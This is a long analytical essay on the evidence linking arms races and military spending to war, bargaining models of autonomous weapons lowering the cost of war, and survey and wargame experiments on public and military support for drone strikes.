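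In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, Sample (2002) extended the work to all militarised disputes between states. Mutual build-ups raised the chance of war when both states were major powers and when both were minor ones, but not when a major power faced a minor one. Among major powers, this link disappeared after 1945. Disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than other disputes in almost all circumstances.

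Wars between major powers have been so rare since 1945 that the data can't reliably separate the effect of nuclear weapons, the obvious explanation for that last result, from that of alliances, trade or luck. Whatever the cause, the pre-1945 record is a poor guide to the United States and China, which are both nuclear-armed major powers, though it is more useful for two middle-sized neighbours with a border dispute.

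### Races that never produced a dispute

Wallace, Diehl and Sample all started from disputes, which creates a selection problem. Their data omit any race that deterred both sides so well that no dispute arose. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 don't. The racing pairs have 20 disputes, 6 of which become wars, and the other pairs have 40 disputes, 8 of which become wars. Someone who looks only at disputes would see that 30% became wars among the racing pairs and 20% among the others, and might conclude that races make war more likely, even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

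The remedy is to list arms races without regard to what came after them. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison did this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) for strategic rivals, pairs of states that see each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. Roughly, they recorded a race when both states raised military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for at least three years and historical evidence suggested that they were arming against each other. Races made both disputes and wars more likely. If build-ups deterred rivals as my invented example supposes, disputes should have become rarer.

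Some of the races on their list were really wartime mobilisation. China and Japan, for example, are listed as racing from 1940 to 1944, when they were already at war. A newer teaching data set, *mmb_war*, leaves out such cases and uses updated records of confrontations between strategic rivals. Of the 95 confrontations that came after the start of a mutual build-up, 20 (21%) killed at least 1,000 people, compared with 180 (8%) of the other 2,229.

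| Count | Wars after a race | Wars without a race | Ratio of the two rates | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace | 23 of 28 | 3 of 71 | 19 | 6 to 60 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 | 10 of 74 | 1.9 | 0.6 to 5.8 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 | 17 of 204 | 3.2 | 1.7 to 6.0 |
| *mmb_war* | 20 of 95 | 180 of 2,229 | 2.6 | 1.7 to 3.9 |

The intervals assume that every case is independent, but wars with many participants break that assumption, so the real uncertainty is greater. Diehl's result conflicts much less with the later ones than the debate suggested, because twelve races were too few to rule out either a modest protective effect or a fivefold increase in risk. Wallace's figure is the outlier. A reasonable reading is that a dispute after an arms race is two to three times as likely to become a war as another dispute, and that most such disputes still don't lead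 to war.

Arms races came before only 20 of the 200 wars in the newest data. If the 95 confrontations that followed arms races had become wars at the ordinary rate of 8%, there would have been about 12 fewer wars, or 6% of the total. So even if the whole association between arms races and war were causal, arms races would account for only a small share of wars.

An arms race may also settle a dispute without war. In *Armaments without War*, Diehl (1985) examined confrontations that ended short of war and found that those following a race tended to end with one side giving in, and seldom in stalemate. The pattern did not appear when only one side had built up its arms.

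Morrow proposed that arms races are more likely to end in war when military superiority swings between the rivals, because a state that is briefly ahead has a reason to attack before its lead disappears. The evidence supported this "robustly but not strongly". Fearon's model shows a similar danger when rivals build at different speeds.

### Arming because war is coming

The most serious difficulty with the whole literature is that states prepare for a war when they expect one. Eritrea and Ethiopia went to war in 1998, after a mutual build-up that arguably began in 1996. The build-up may have made the war more likely, or both governments may have bought weapons because they saw a fight coming, and the dates fit either explanation.

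This kind of reverse causation could produce the entire association. Suppose that arms races have no effect on war, and that 100 out of 1,000 disputes concern something both governments think worth fighting over. Both sides arm first in half of these 100 disputes, and 40% of the 100 become wars whether or not the states armed. In the other 900 disputes, 5% of the pairs arm first and 5% become wars, again regardless of arming. Then 95 disputes follow a race, and about 23% of them become wars, compared with 7% of the rest. These invented figures are very close to the real ones, which are 21% and 8%.

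Gibler and colleagues tried to address this problem by estimating separately how states enter disputes and how disputes become wars. Arms races were still associated with both. Comparing rivals only with other rivals also helps, because it excludes pairs of states with no quarrel. But some rivalries are far more hostile than others, and a rivalry can grow more hostile over time, so part of the problem remains.

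Studies disagree about whether the link between arms races and war depends on long-standing rivalry. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) found that it does, in a study covering 1816 to 2000. Susan Sample (2012) separated disputes between rivals from other disputes, trying three definitions of rivalry, and found that mutual build-ups substantially raised the chance of war in both groups.

Researchers disagree about whether past arms races led to war partly because they disagree about what counts as an arms race. According to Nioutsikos, research on Greece and Turkey has reached a stalemate because whether a mutual build-up is an arms race depends on the states' motives, which are hard to determine. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace*, which models conflict as a series of decisions, concludes that empirical work is likely to be biased towards the idea that deterrence brings peace. In its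 model, arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, and the absence of one can sometimes lead to violence.

### Military spending and conflict since 1948

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines what happens after a country raises its military budget, whether or not it is in an arms race. The paper covers 161 countries over 75 years and counts a country as in conflict in any year when it took part in fighting that killed at least 25 people in battle. Countries were in conflict in 26% of all country-years, but the great majority of these conflicts were between a government and rebels. Only 3% of country-years involved a conflict between states.

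The study compares each country with itself at other times, which controls for lasting differences between countries, such as hostile neighbours. It also controls for changes that affect the whole world in a given year and for whether the country was in conflict the year before, by far the best predictor of conflict. The study has no natural experiment, meaning an event that changed military budgets for reasons unrelated to the risk of war.

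Benmelech and Monteiro argue that governments spend more on their militaries when they expect a conflict, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. If spending still appears harmless, it probably is harmless or even protective. This argument works as long as that is the main source of error, but a bias in the other direction is also possible. An economic crisis, for example, might lead a government to cut its military budget and also provoke a rebellion, making higher spending look protective. Adding national income to the analysis hardly changed the estimates, which makes that particular explanation less likely.

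In the short run, a 12% rise in military spending, the average size of a yearly change, was associated with an increase of about 0.05 percentage points in the chance of conflict, or 0.18% of the average risk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over ten to twenty years, the same rise was associated with a fall of about 0.6 points, or 2.4% of the average risk. That reduction is small for the money spent. A country that raised spending by 12% every year for a decade would triple its budget and lower its risk by an estimated 8.3%, which would take its chance of being in conflict in a given year from about 26% to 24%.

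The long-run decline in conflict risk came from democracies, where a 12% rise in spending went with a 3.6% lower risk. Among autocracies, the estimate was a 0.84% higher risk, which is little or no effect. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest that democracies more often arm to deter, while autocracies sometimes arm to attack. The decline was also limited to conflicts with rebels and other non-state groups. Spending had no discernible effect on conflict between states, the kind that matters most for an arms race.

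Higher military spending made wars deadlier. When all the participants in a conflict together spent 12% more, battle deaths rose by 1.8% a year. A country that spent 12% more than before suffered 3.4% fewer deaths of its own, although the authors warn that their method may exaggerate this effect. It was also slightly more likely to win, by about half a percent. Wars did not become much rarer, although under the bargaining model, deadlier wars should leave more room for a deal.

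### Why both sets of findings can be right

Benmelech and Monteiro's finding that military spending has a negligible effect on war is compatible with the two- to threefold increase in the arms-race studies, because they measure different things. Benmelech and Monteiro follow one country's budget at a time, which may rise because of a rebellion, an oil boom or a pay increase for soldiers. Only some of these increases provoke a rival to respond. The arms-race studies focus on the unusual cases in which two hostile states both arm quickly for several years. The effect of a few dangerous races could easily be too small to notice in an average over thousands of ordinary budgets.

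The studies also measured different outcomes. Wallace, Diehl and Sample asked whether an existing dispute between states became a war. Benmelech and Monteiro asked whether a country was in any conflict at all, so a continuing civil war counts the same as a new invasion. Their data also start in 1948, after the two world wars and around the time Sample's pattern among the major powers disappeared. They found a positive short-run effect when they used only data from before 1997, and it had been shrinking since the 1970s. They attributed this partly to the declining share of wars between states.

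They also tested pairs of countries, which should come closer to an arms race, but they measured the two countries' combined spending. If two rivals each spend 100, the total rises to 222 whether one goes up to 122 or both go up to 111, so the test does not distinguish a one-sided build-up from a race. Combined spending had no significant effect on direct fighting between the two states.

An effect appeared when the analysis included indirect conflict, in which one state supports the other's enemies. An 11% rise in combined spending was then associated with a fall of about 5% in the risk of conflict ten years later. This result is fragile because it rests on at most 61 conflicts and includes only pairs of states that fought at least once, directly or indirectly, between 1948 and 2023. That excludes rivals that armed but never fought, the cases in which deterrence may have worked best. When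 all pairs were included, the effect was no longer significant. The abstract's claim that higher spending "causes a decrease in bilateral interstate conflict" is therefore stronger than the evidence for it.

### What carries over to AI

The historical association is a reason to worry when two hostile states build up autonomous weapons in response to each other, especially if they also dispute territory. It does not justify applying the 21% figure to the United States and China, because Sample found no such association among major powers after 1945. *mmb_war* excludes build-ups like the wartime drone race between Russia and Ukraine.

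A race in military software could go undetected by measures based on military spending and personnel. If AI takes up about 1% of a defence budget, as Scharre estimated for the United States, doubling AI spending raises the total by only 1%, far below the 8% a year that Gibler and colleagues required to count as an arms race. A state that replaced soldiers with machines could grow stronger while its personnel numbers fell. A large rise in a defence budget may also have little to do with AI.

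Better spending figures would solve only part of this problem. ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending* describes a 2025 data set that combines existing estimates, which often have gaps or contradict one another. The data set should help researchers date ordinary build-ups more accurately, but it still measures only spending.

The Correlates of War project's new records of which weapons each state has are more promising. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Technology Data (v1.0)*, track every state's adoption of 29 technologies, from percussion-lock muskets to armed drones, for each year from 1816 to 2023. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023*, a journal article from April 2026, raises the number to 31. Researchers could use these data to compare pairs of rivals in which neither state, only one, or both have armed drones, and check whether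 disputes and wars become more common as a pair moves from one group to the next.

Such a comparison would still cover drones in general, most of which people steer remotely, and it would stop before the enormous growth in production since 2023. Adoption is also a poor measure of quantity, since a state with a dozen armed drones counts the same as a state with a million. Reverse causation would remain a problem, because states that expect to fight are likely to buy drones first. The longer history in the data may be more useful for now. Researchers could use it to test Morrow's idea about temporary advantages directly, by checking whether rivals fought more often in years when one had adopted a new weapon and the other had not yet caught up.

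## What follows if only one state has autonomous weapons?

Most warnings about autonomous weapons describe a one-sided war in which a rich state sends machines, its opponent sends people, and only the opponent loses soldiers. The statistics on arms races can't show what happens in this case, because researchers looked for pairs of states that both armed. The worry rests mainly on theory, with some support from experience with piloted drones.

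### The cheap-war argument

When a government starts a war, soldiers usually die, support for the war falls, and the leader may lose office. If machines do most of the fighting, these risks are much smaller, and the government may start wars it would otherwise have avoided.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues made this argument clearly. They expected more wars even if autonomous weapons obeyed basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than conventional war does, an assumption they called optimistic. The effect requires only machines good enough to take over soldiers' jobs, not superhuman AI. It grows as the machines improve, so engineers can't remove it by making the weapons more accurate.

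They argued that autonomous weapons make it politically easier to invade a much weaker state, because fewer of the attacker's own people die. The weaker state also loses its usual deterrent, the threat of killing the invader's soldiers, and may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians instead. Between peers, they expected "low intensity" clashes that are easier to start and might escalate into a broader war. Peers can usually build autonomous weapons too, so this last claim mostly applies when both sides have them.

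Simmons-Edler and colleagues also pointed out that additional wars could cancel out the lives saved in each one, and it might not take many. Suppose the attacker's soldiers account for 10% of all deaths in a war against a weak state, and machines prevent all of those deaths. An 11% rise in the number of such wars would then bring total deaths back to where they started. The rise would have to be larger if the machines also killed fewer people on the other side.

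Secrecy could further reduce the political backlash against war. With fewer soldiers and reporters at the front, voters and even civilian leaders may learn less about war crimes or weapons that perform badly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore wanted governments to keep a meaningful human presence on the battlefield and never to field combat units made up entirely of machines. This would deliberately keep some soldiers in danger so that leaders still risk a backlash when they start a war. They allowed one exception if an aggressor developed autonomous weapons that nothing else could counter, because other states might then need their own as a deterrent.

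This is a position paper, and it tests none of these predictions. Its argument depends on the premise that governments hold back from war because they fear casualties. Experiments can test that premise, and RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023) found that robots made no significant difference to Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention. Governments also have other reasons to avoid war, including its financial cost, the reaction of allies and the chance of retaliation on their own territory.

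### How the weaker side responds

In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Erik Gartzke examined what the state without machines would do in a "one-sided techno-war", in which one force fights with robots and the other with people. He was writing about remotely piloted vehicles, and his early examples were American operations in Pakistan and Yemen. His reasoning also applies to autonomous weapons because it depends on one side having no people on the battlefield, regardless of who or what controls its machines.

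Like Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Gartzke expected a state with autonomous weapons to use force more often, since it would need less political support to do so. But he thought each use of force would achieve less. Wars settle disputes partly by revealing how much loss each side will accept, and a government that loses a robot reveals very little. Using robots may even make the government look weak, because its opponent can infer that it is sensitive to casualties and may suspect that it joined the fight only because it expected to lose few people.

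Fighting the weapons directly makes little sense for the weaker side, because it would lose people while destroying equipment that the enemy can replace. If it isn't willing to give in, it has to find people to hurt somewhere else. Gartzke expected it to attack the leaders, supply lines, allies and eventually civilians of the state that owns the weapons. He used Somalia to show how well inflicting casualties can work. President Clinton decided to withdraw after the warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid's forces killed 18 Americans there. Those Americans were soldiers on the ground, so Aidid would have had to find other people to attack if the United States had sent only machines.

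Gartzke also expected such wars to last longer. The weaker side avoids decisive battles because it would lose them, and it hopes the stronger side will tire first. The weaker side also often has more at stake, because it is fighting at home against a distant power.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) similarly concludes that uncrewed warfare puts civilians in more danger and makes wars harder to stop, but it attributes these effects to human control of the machines rather than a lack of it. It cites General Matthew Ridgway's warning in the 1950s against relying on air and naval power to win wars the "cheap and easy way". Such a war can lead to a loss of control on the ground that only large numbers of foot soldiers can reverse.

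Gartzke wrote that automation would increase uses of force, but also that it would mainly move conflict from one place to another. Where both sides can see that the state with autonomous weapons would win, the weaker side has good reason to concede, so some fights never happen. Elsewhere, a government may use force over matters it once considered too minor to risk soldiers for. Gartzke believed the overall result would be more frequent but less intense violence, though his argument does not establish that the added conflicts would outnumber those avoided.

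Machines might also make conquest more attractive. Occupying a country takes many people, and Gartzke suggested that this need for manpower helped to end European colonialism. Cheap ground robots that could patrol streets might make holding territory worthwhile again. In Fearon's model of arming, a small increase in the winner's gains from conquest was enough to turn a stable peace into immediate war, so easier occupation could matter more than the lives saved in the invasion itself. The argument about occupation is also the most speculative part of Gartzke's article. Its nearest example is Israel's use of remotely controlled systems to patrol its borders, which is much easier than governing a hostile city.

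Gartzke's prediction of long wars against civilians fits armed groups better than states, because a militia can hide in a city, while a government's ministries, power stations and barracks are at known locations and can all be destroyed. I expect most weak states would concede early or collapse quickly, and a long war would follow only if an insurgency took over. Gartzke himself noted that the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan were quick and met little effective resistance.

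### Why a cheap threat can be believed

The state with autonomous weapons might not have to fight if its threats worked. Threats often fail because any government would like to win by bluffing, which gives its opponent reason to doubt it. The usual solution is a costly signal, an action that carries losses or risks that a bluffer would not accept.

A government can show that it is willing to fight in two main ways. It can spend money that it won't get back, for example by moving an army to the border. Or it can arrange to suffer later if it backs down, for example by making a public promise that voters will remember. A tripwire force, a small body of troops stationed where an attack would certainly kill many of them, does some of both. It is expensive to maintain, and the deaths would make it hard for the government to stay out of the war.

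A fleet of drones seems a poor signal by this standard, since sending it costs little and puts no crew at risk. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) argues that such a fleet can still be an effective signal against a weak target. In its model, a challenger with autonomous weapons makes a demand of a target without them. The challenger is willing to fight if *pv* is greater than *c*, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value it places on the prize and *c* is its cost of war. The target doesn't know *v* or *c* exactly. Drawing on earlier models by Fearon, the paper concludes that a challenger needs a smaller signal as *c* falls.

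Suppose, for illustration, that the challenger would win with probability 0.8 and war would cost it 4. It is willing to fight only if it values the prize at more than 5, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. If its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, half of all possible challengers would be bluffing if they threatened war. Some bluffers value the prize at almost 5 and would give up nearly that much to get it without a war, so a signal has to cost 5 to rule out every bluff. Now suppose autonomous weapons reduce the cost of war from 4 to 1. Any challenger that values the prize at more than 1.25 is willing to fight, which covers 87.5% of them, and a signal costing 1.25 rules out the rest. The threat is more believable before the challenger sends any signal, and the signal needed to prove it costs a quarter as much.

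The argument that a state with autonomous weapons can fight at low cost applies in full only when its target cannot hurt it by other means. Sterbenz and Trager separated the cost of sending force abroad, which autonomous weapons reduce, from the total cost of war, which depends largely on what the enemy can do in return. If the target has missiles that can reach the challenger's cities, moving some drones to the border does little to show that the challenger is willing to fight, even if the target has no autonomous weapons of its own. To show that, the challenger would still need to put troops at risk or spend heavily.

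That condition also explains most of the apparent disagreement with Gartzke, who thought that machines made resolve harder to show. If the war will stay confined to machines, the challenger only has to show that it would use them, which it does by sending them. But if the target can attack the challenger's own population, the challenger also has to show that it would carry on after losing people, and it can't show that by sending machines.

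Sterbenz and Trager did not expect low-risk threats to make diplomacy peaceful. Very powerful states already struggle to make private warnings believable because they risk so little by making demands, and autonomous weapons could make this worse. Such states may come to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats. A reputation can prevent some wars by showing what a state will fight for, but it also gives both sides a reason not to back down, even when they would otherwise prefer to compromise.

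They also expected states with autonomous weapons to enter disputes that they once would have considered not worth the trouble. They suggested that American involvement in Pakistan, Afghanistan and Yemen may partly reflect this, and noted that the United States carried out 568 drone strikes from 2002 to 2015 without a pilot casualty. Humans piloted those drones remotely. The United States was also fighting terrorism, which gave it other reasons to act, so the strikes don't show what it would have done without drones.

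### Testing the argument with the bargaining model

The argument that autonomous weapons lower A's cost of war explains why A would be more willing to fight, but not why B would let a war happen when it could offer A a better deal. In the earlier bargaining example, cutting A's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.02 raised the smallest share A would accept from 0.5 to 0.58, but B would still concede up to 0.75. If the two governments always settled at the midpoint of that range, A's share would rise from 0.625 to 0.665 without a war.

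A new dispute can still appear. Suppose A already holds 0.55 of the prize. Before it had autonomous weapons, it expected only 0.5 from war, so it did not challenge the division. Now it expects 0.58 and can credibly demand more. If B knows this, it gives up at least another 0.03 and there is no war. B is still worse off, but its loss would not appear in a count of wars.

In this model, a lower cost of war for A can cause fighting only if something is uncertain. In the standard case, A makes a single demand, which B either accepts or fights over. B knows its own cost of war, *b*, but A knows only that *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between a low value *L* and a high value *H*.

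Let A demand a share of *p* + *d*. If B accepts, it keeps 1 − *p* − *d*, and if it fights it expects 1 − *p* − *b*. B therefore fights whenever *b* is less than *d*, which happens with probability (*d* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*). A's average result is

*p* + [*d*(*H* − *d*) − *a*(*d* − *L*)]/(*H* − *L*)

The first term in the square brackets reflects the extra share A gains when B accepts, and the second reflects A's losses when B fights. A small increase in *d* changes the total in proportion to *H* − 2*d* − *a*. A should therefore keep raising its demand until that expression reaches zero, which gives

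*d* = (*H* − *a*)/2

probability of war = (*H* − *a* − 2*L*)/(2(*H* − *L*))

These results hold when *a* is less than *H* − 2*L*. If war costs A more than that, A's best choice is to demand only *p* + *L*, which B will accept whatever its own cost of war. The table uses *L* = 0.10 and *H* = 0.30 as illustrative values, not estimates for any real dispute.

| A's cost of war | A's demand above *p* | Probability of war |
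| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.06 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 0.03 | 0.135 | 17.5% |
| 0 | 0.15 | 25% |

Halving A's cost of war from 0.06 to 0.03 raises the risk of war from 10% to 17.5%. A refusal now hurts A less, so A risks a larger demand, which gains more if B accepts. The governments that refuse are those for which war is least costly, perhaps because they care little about their own losses. Sterbenz and Trager cite earlier formal work by Banks and by Fey and Ramsay for the same claim, that lower costs of war make conflict more likely.

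The example also supports the point that making war less damaging for one side can increase the total damage. If A's losses in a war would equal 0.06 of the prize, the expected loss to both sides combined, allowing for the chance that there is no war, is 0.017 of the prize. If A's losses would be only 0.03, the combined expected loss is about 0.026, or about 50% more. A's own expected loss falls slightly, so B bears all of the increase.

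The result can reverse if A's cost is the unknown one. Suppose war would cost B 0.10, A's cost could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35, and B makes the single offer. The same algebra, with the roles exchanged, gives a 25% chance of war. If machines halve every possible value of A's cost, to between 0.025 and 0.175, the chance falls to about 8%, because B now knows that A's cost is low and makes a much more generous offer. This is close to Sterbenz and Trager's believable threat, in which war is less likely because B concedes more.

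But if machines lower only the bottom of the range, from 0.05 to 0.025, and the top stays at 0.35, B knows less about A than before, and the chance of war rises from 25% to about 31%. The range could widen in this way if B couldn't tell whether A's government would still need to send troops, or how A's voters would react to attacks at home. So the one-sided case is most dangerous when the machines make A more willing to fight without making its limits any clearer to B.

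### How cheap would such a war be?

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of the American institute RAND replied to several of these fears. One of the six ways is by lowering the costs of aggression. According to RAND's summary, they think none of the six is likely to set off a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the remaining risk.

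These are good reasons to doubt that cheap machines would bring the United States and China to war. They apply much less to a weak state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, so this reply does little to weaken the first claim by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, about attacks on weak opponents.

Another objection is that drones supplement soldiers without replacing them, and that they remain expensive. The war in Ukraine partly supports this. CSIS reports that the Ukrainian military aims to replace soldiers in direct combat, but found that fully autonomous warfare was still an aspiration. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argues that fighters in many recent conflicts have used drones for surveillance and as a cheaper kind of indirect fire, and that this has not revolutionised warfare. But drones have already replaced some soldiers at the very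 front. CSIS quotes a Russian soldier who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered.

Even partial replacement would raise the risk of war in the first version of the bargaining example, where every reduction of 0.01 in A's cost adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk, as long as that cost is below 0.10. If drones only cut A's cost from 0.06 to 0.05, the risk rises from 10% to 12.5%. The objection is strongest for wars of conquest, where an army must hold the ground it takes and most casualties may come during the occupation.

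Once a state has bought autonomous weapons, their purchase price should not affect its decision to attack, because it can't recover the money by staying at peace. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the American manufacturer Kratos, which says it can build its Valkyrie combat drone for $2 million to $5 million, less than a crewed aircraft costs. A thousand of them would still cost billions, but for a government that already owns them, the relevant expense is using the fleet and replacing any losses. A large drone budget can therefore make it cheaper to start a war, even though it makes preparing for one more expensive.

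A better reason for caution is that the opponent may acquire uncrewed weapons too, so a government that attacks because it expects a one-sided war may not get one. The War Room article describes resistance fighters in Myanmar who used 3D printers and converted Chinese civilian drones to carry mortar rounds, and Houthi forces in Yemen whose cheap drones the US Navy had to shoot down with far more expensive munitions. These weapons are not necessarily autonomous, but they show that a poor opponent can obtain uncrewed weapons and use them to make the war harder or more expensive for its enemy.

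## Do governments use force more readily when machines take the risks?

The argument that governments use force more readily when machines take the risks depends on people approving attacks by machines that they would reject if soldiers had to carry them out. Researchers have tested this mostly with imaginary crises involving remotely piloted drones. Participants read about a planned attack or a lost aircraft, and the researchers vary whether anyone is on board.

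### Public support

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) asked Americans to judge a plan to attack al Qaeda training camps in Yemen. Each participant read one of three versions, in which drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers would carry out the attack, and rated it on a seven-point scale. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults and another 1,202 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

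In the representative sample, the odds that someone gave the plan the highest rating were 28% lower when it used paratroopers instead of drones. For example, if 40% of people gave the drone attack the top rating, about 32% would give it to the paratrooper attack. Without adjustment for age, party and other traits, the odds were 21% lower, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The gap was clearer in the online sample, where the odds were 35% to 37% lower. Neither sample showed a significant difference between drones and crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that after decades of American control of the air, the public already regards air strikes as nearly safe for pilots.

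People who read about drones expected far fewer American casualties, but about the same chance of success and the same harm to civilians, which suggests that concern for soldiers' lives explains the gap. The drone version said that no American personnel would be at risk, which may have exaggerated the effect, but another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments omitted this and produced the same pattern. In that experiment, a high risk of civilian deaths or a good chance of success changed people's choices more than the switch from ground troops to drones did. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a decision toward war only when the public was closely divided.

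Even this may overstate the effect. Leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict, so someone who reads about a drone strike may imagine a smaller war than someone who reads about ground troops. Jared McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, tried to account for this and found no difference in support between drones and ground troops. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, lists the paper as a failed replication of the book, a judgment based on the paper's abstract.

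In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019) gave two groups of American adults a different scenario. A rival state is developing chemical weapons, and the United States plans to destroy the factory with ground forces, crewed bombers or drones. He asked 303 people whether the United States should launch the operation, and 1,609 others whether they approved of the government's plan. The larger group also read that success was either likely or unlikely.

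| Force used | Would launch | Approve, success unlikely | Approve, success likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground forces | 61% | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed bombers | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 57% | 40% | 77% |

The smaller survey showed no significant effect of the weapon, but in the larger one drones had a 24-point advantage over ground forces. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, because the smaller survey's results are hard to reconcile with an advantage of more than about 10 points. Lin-Greenberg prefers the second question, since nobody asks ordinary citizens whether to launch an operation. That is reasonable, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the researcher words the question. *Prone to Drone*, another series of experiments, also found that people supported force more when it involved drones rather than ground forces, because they saw drones as less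 risky.

The chance of success affected approval more than the choice between drones and ground forces. Raising that chance from low to high increased approval by 37 to 41 points, and more people approved of ground forces that would probably succeed than of drones that would probably fail.

For CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald asked 2,148 Americans whether they preferred a crewed strike, an uncrewed strike, either or neither. When the enemy had strong air defences, 58% chose uncrewed aircraft, compared with 23% when it had none, but the share who wanted no strike did not change significantly. When the target had little value, people tended to reject a strike by any aircraft. Schneider and Macdonald took these results as evidence against the idea that drones draw the public into conflicts it would otherwise avoid.

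The study's design can't settle that question, because everyone had the option of drones. Some of the 58% might have rejected the strike if crewed aircraft had been the only choice. If people were more willing to use force when drones take the risk, we would expect their support to hold steady as the danger to pilots rose, because drones could carry out the strike instead.

All these surveys also measure opinion before the fighting starts. Walsh and Schulzke point out that the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq had considerable support early on and lost it later. If deaths among a country's own soldiers reduce support over the years, machines could do more to prolong wars than to start them, and a survey about a single planned attack would not show this.

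The RAND dissertation that found robots had no significant effect on Russian opinion is unusual because it studies autonomous weapons. It was submitted in August 2023, and RAND published it in July 2026. Moral arguments changed people's minds the most. The result for robots is evidence against a large effect on public opinion, but it does not rule out a small one, and people in an authoritarian state may not answer questions about war frankly. The Russian government also depends less on public approval than an elected one does. The dissertation's game-theoretic model gives other reasons why such weapons could encourage war.

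### Officers and presidents

Lin-Greenberg gave the chemical weapons scenario to 78 military staff and students at two US Air Force colleges and asked what they would advise as planners at a regional command. In the group given ground forces, 8% would launch the operation, compared with 31% in the group given a crewed bomber and 63% in the group given a drone. Each group had only 25 to 27 people, so the true gap between drones and bombers could be anywhere from about 7 to 58 percentage points.

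A third of the officers in the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces. Some in the bomber group said they would rather have sent a drone or a cruise missile. But 10 of the 27 in the drone group advised against the attack. Some officers worried that a failed strike would provoke the use of the weapons it was meant to destroy.

The weapon mattered much more to officers than to the 303 members of the public who answered nearly the same question. Lin-Greenberg suggests that the public may know too little to judge the risks of each operation, and that officers would face the consequences of a failure. If so, the weaker results from public surveys may understate how much drones change military advice. But civilian leaders make the final decision, and these experiments did not include them.

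In a wargame, Lin-Greenberg asked seven teams with military experience to photograph a suspected training camp along a tense border. They could send a crewed aircraft or a drone with similar sensors. Six teams sent only a drone, and the seventh sent both. Every team thought the drone posed less risk to American lives. This shows that planners use drones in place of crews when they can. But the teams had to fly a mission either way, so the wargame doesn't show that drones lead to missions that would not otherwise happen.

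The same problem affects research on presidents. In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, Julia Macdonald and Schneider (2017) used the verbs George W. Bush and Barack Obama chose to estimate how willing each was to take risks, then compared this with their choice of weapons in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. According to their summary, *How Will Trump Wage War?*, in Political Violence at a Glance, Obama was averse to risk and relied heavily on drones for air strikes, while Bush was readier to use crewed aircraft. Uncrewed strikes rose from around 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

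Comparing only two presidents can't separate the effect of personality from everything else that changed. The technology improved over the same years, and Walsh and Schulzke note that Bush had already sped up drone strikes in 2008 and loosened the rules for choosing targets. The increase may also include strikes that would have happened anyway with other weapons, though some testimony suggests that this isn't true of all of them. CNAS (2018) published an account by someone who had sat in on American policy meetings, which attributed part of the appeal of drones to their having "offered options where previously there were none".

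Drones may also weaken legal limits on the use of force. The War Powers Resolution requires an American president to notify Congress within 48 hours of deploying forces and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. FPRI's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* argues that a president who sent only machines might claim the law did not apply. A leader who could avoid a vote in Congress would need less public support, and opinion surveys can't measure this effect.

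Iran, for example, seems to have violated Pakistan's airspace more often once it had drones. Lin-Greenberg reports that it rarely did so before 2017, although it owned hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have flown reconnaissance missions. Iran built up a drone fleet during the 2010s, and in 2017 its drones crossed the border several times. Pakistani jets shot one down that June. Relations between the two countries may have changed for other reasons, so one case can't show that the drones were responsible.

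The Correlates of War data on which states have armed drones could support a broader test. That test would have to account for reverse causation and for how scholars count disputes. A drone that strays over a border can count as a militarised dispute, so acquiring drones could raise the number of recorded disputes without making war more likely.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

If drones lead states to use force more often, the danger depends on how states respond to the incidents that follow. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this with 28 people with military experience, split into seven teams. In the scenario, a fictional country shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally. Four teams read that it was a drone, and three read that it was a plane whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

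All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the three teams proposing strikes would be exactly the three that had lost a crew only one time in 35. The experiment tells us less about how rarely teams would retaliate for a drone. Even if half of all such teams would strike back, all four in a group of four would hold back about one time in 16.

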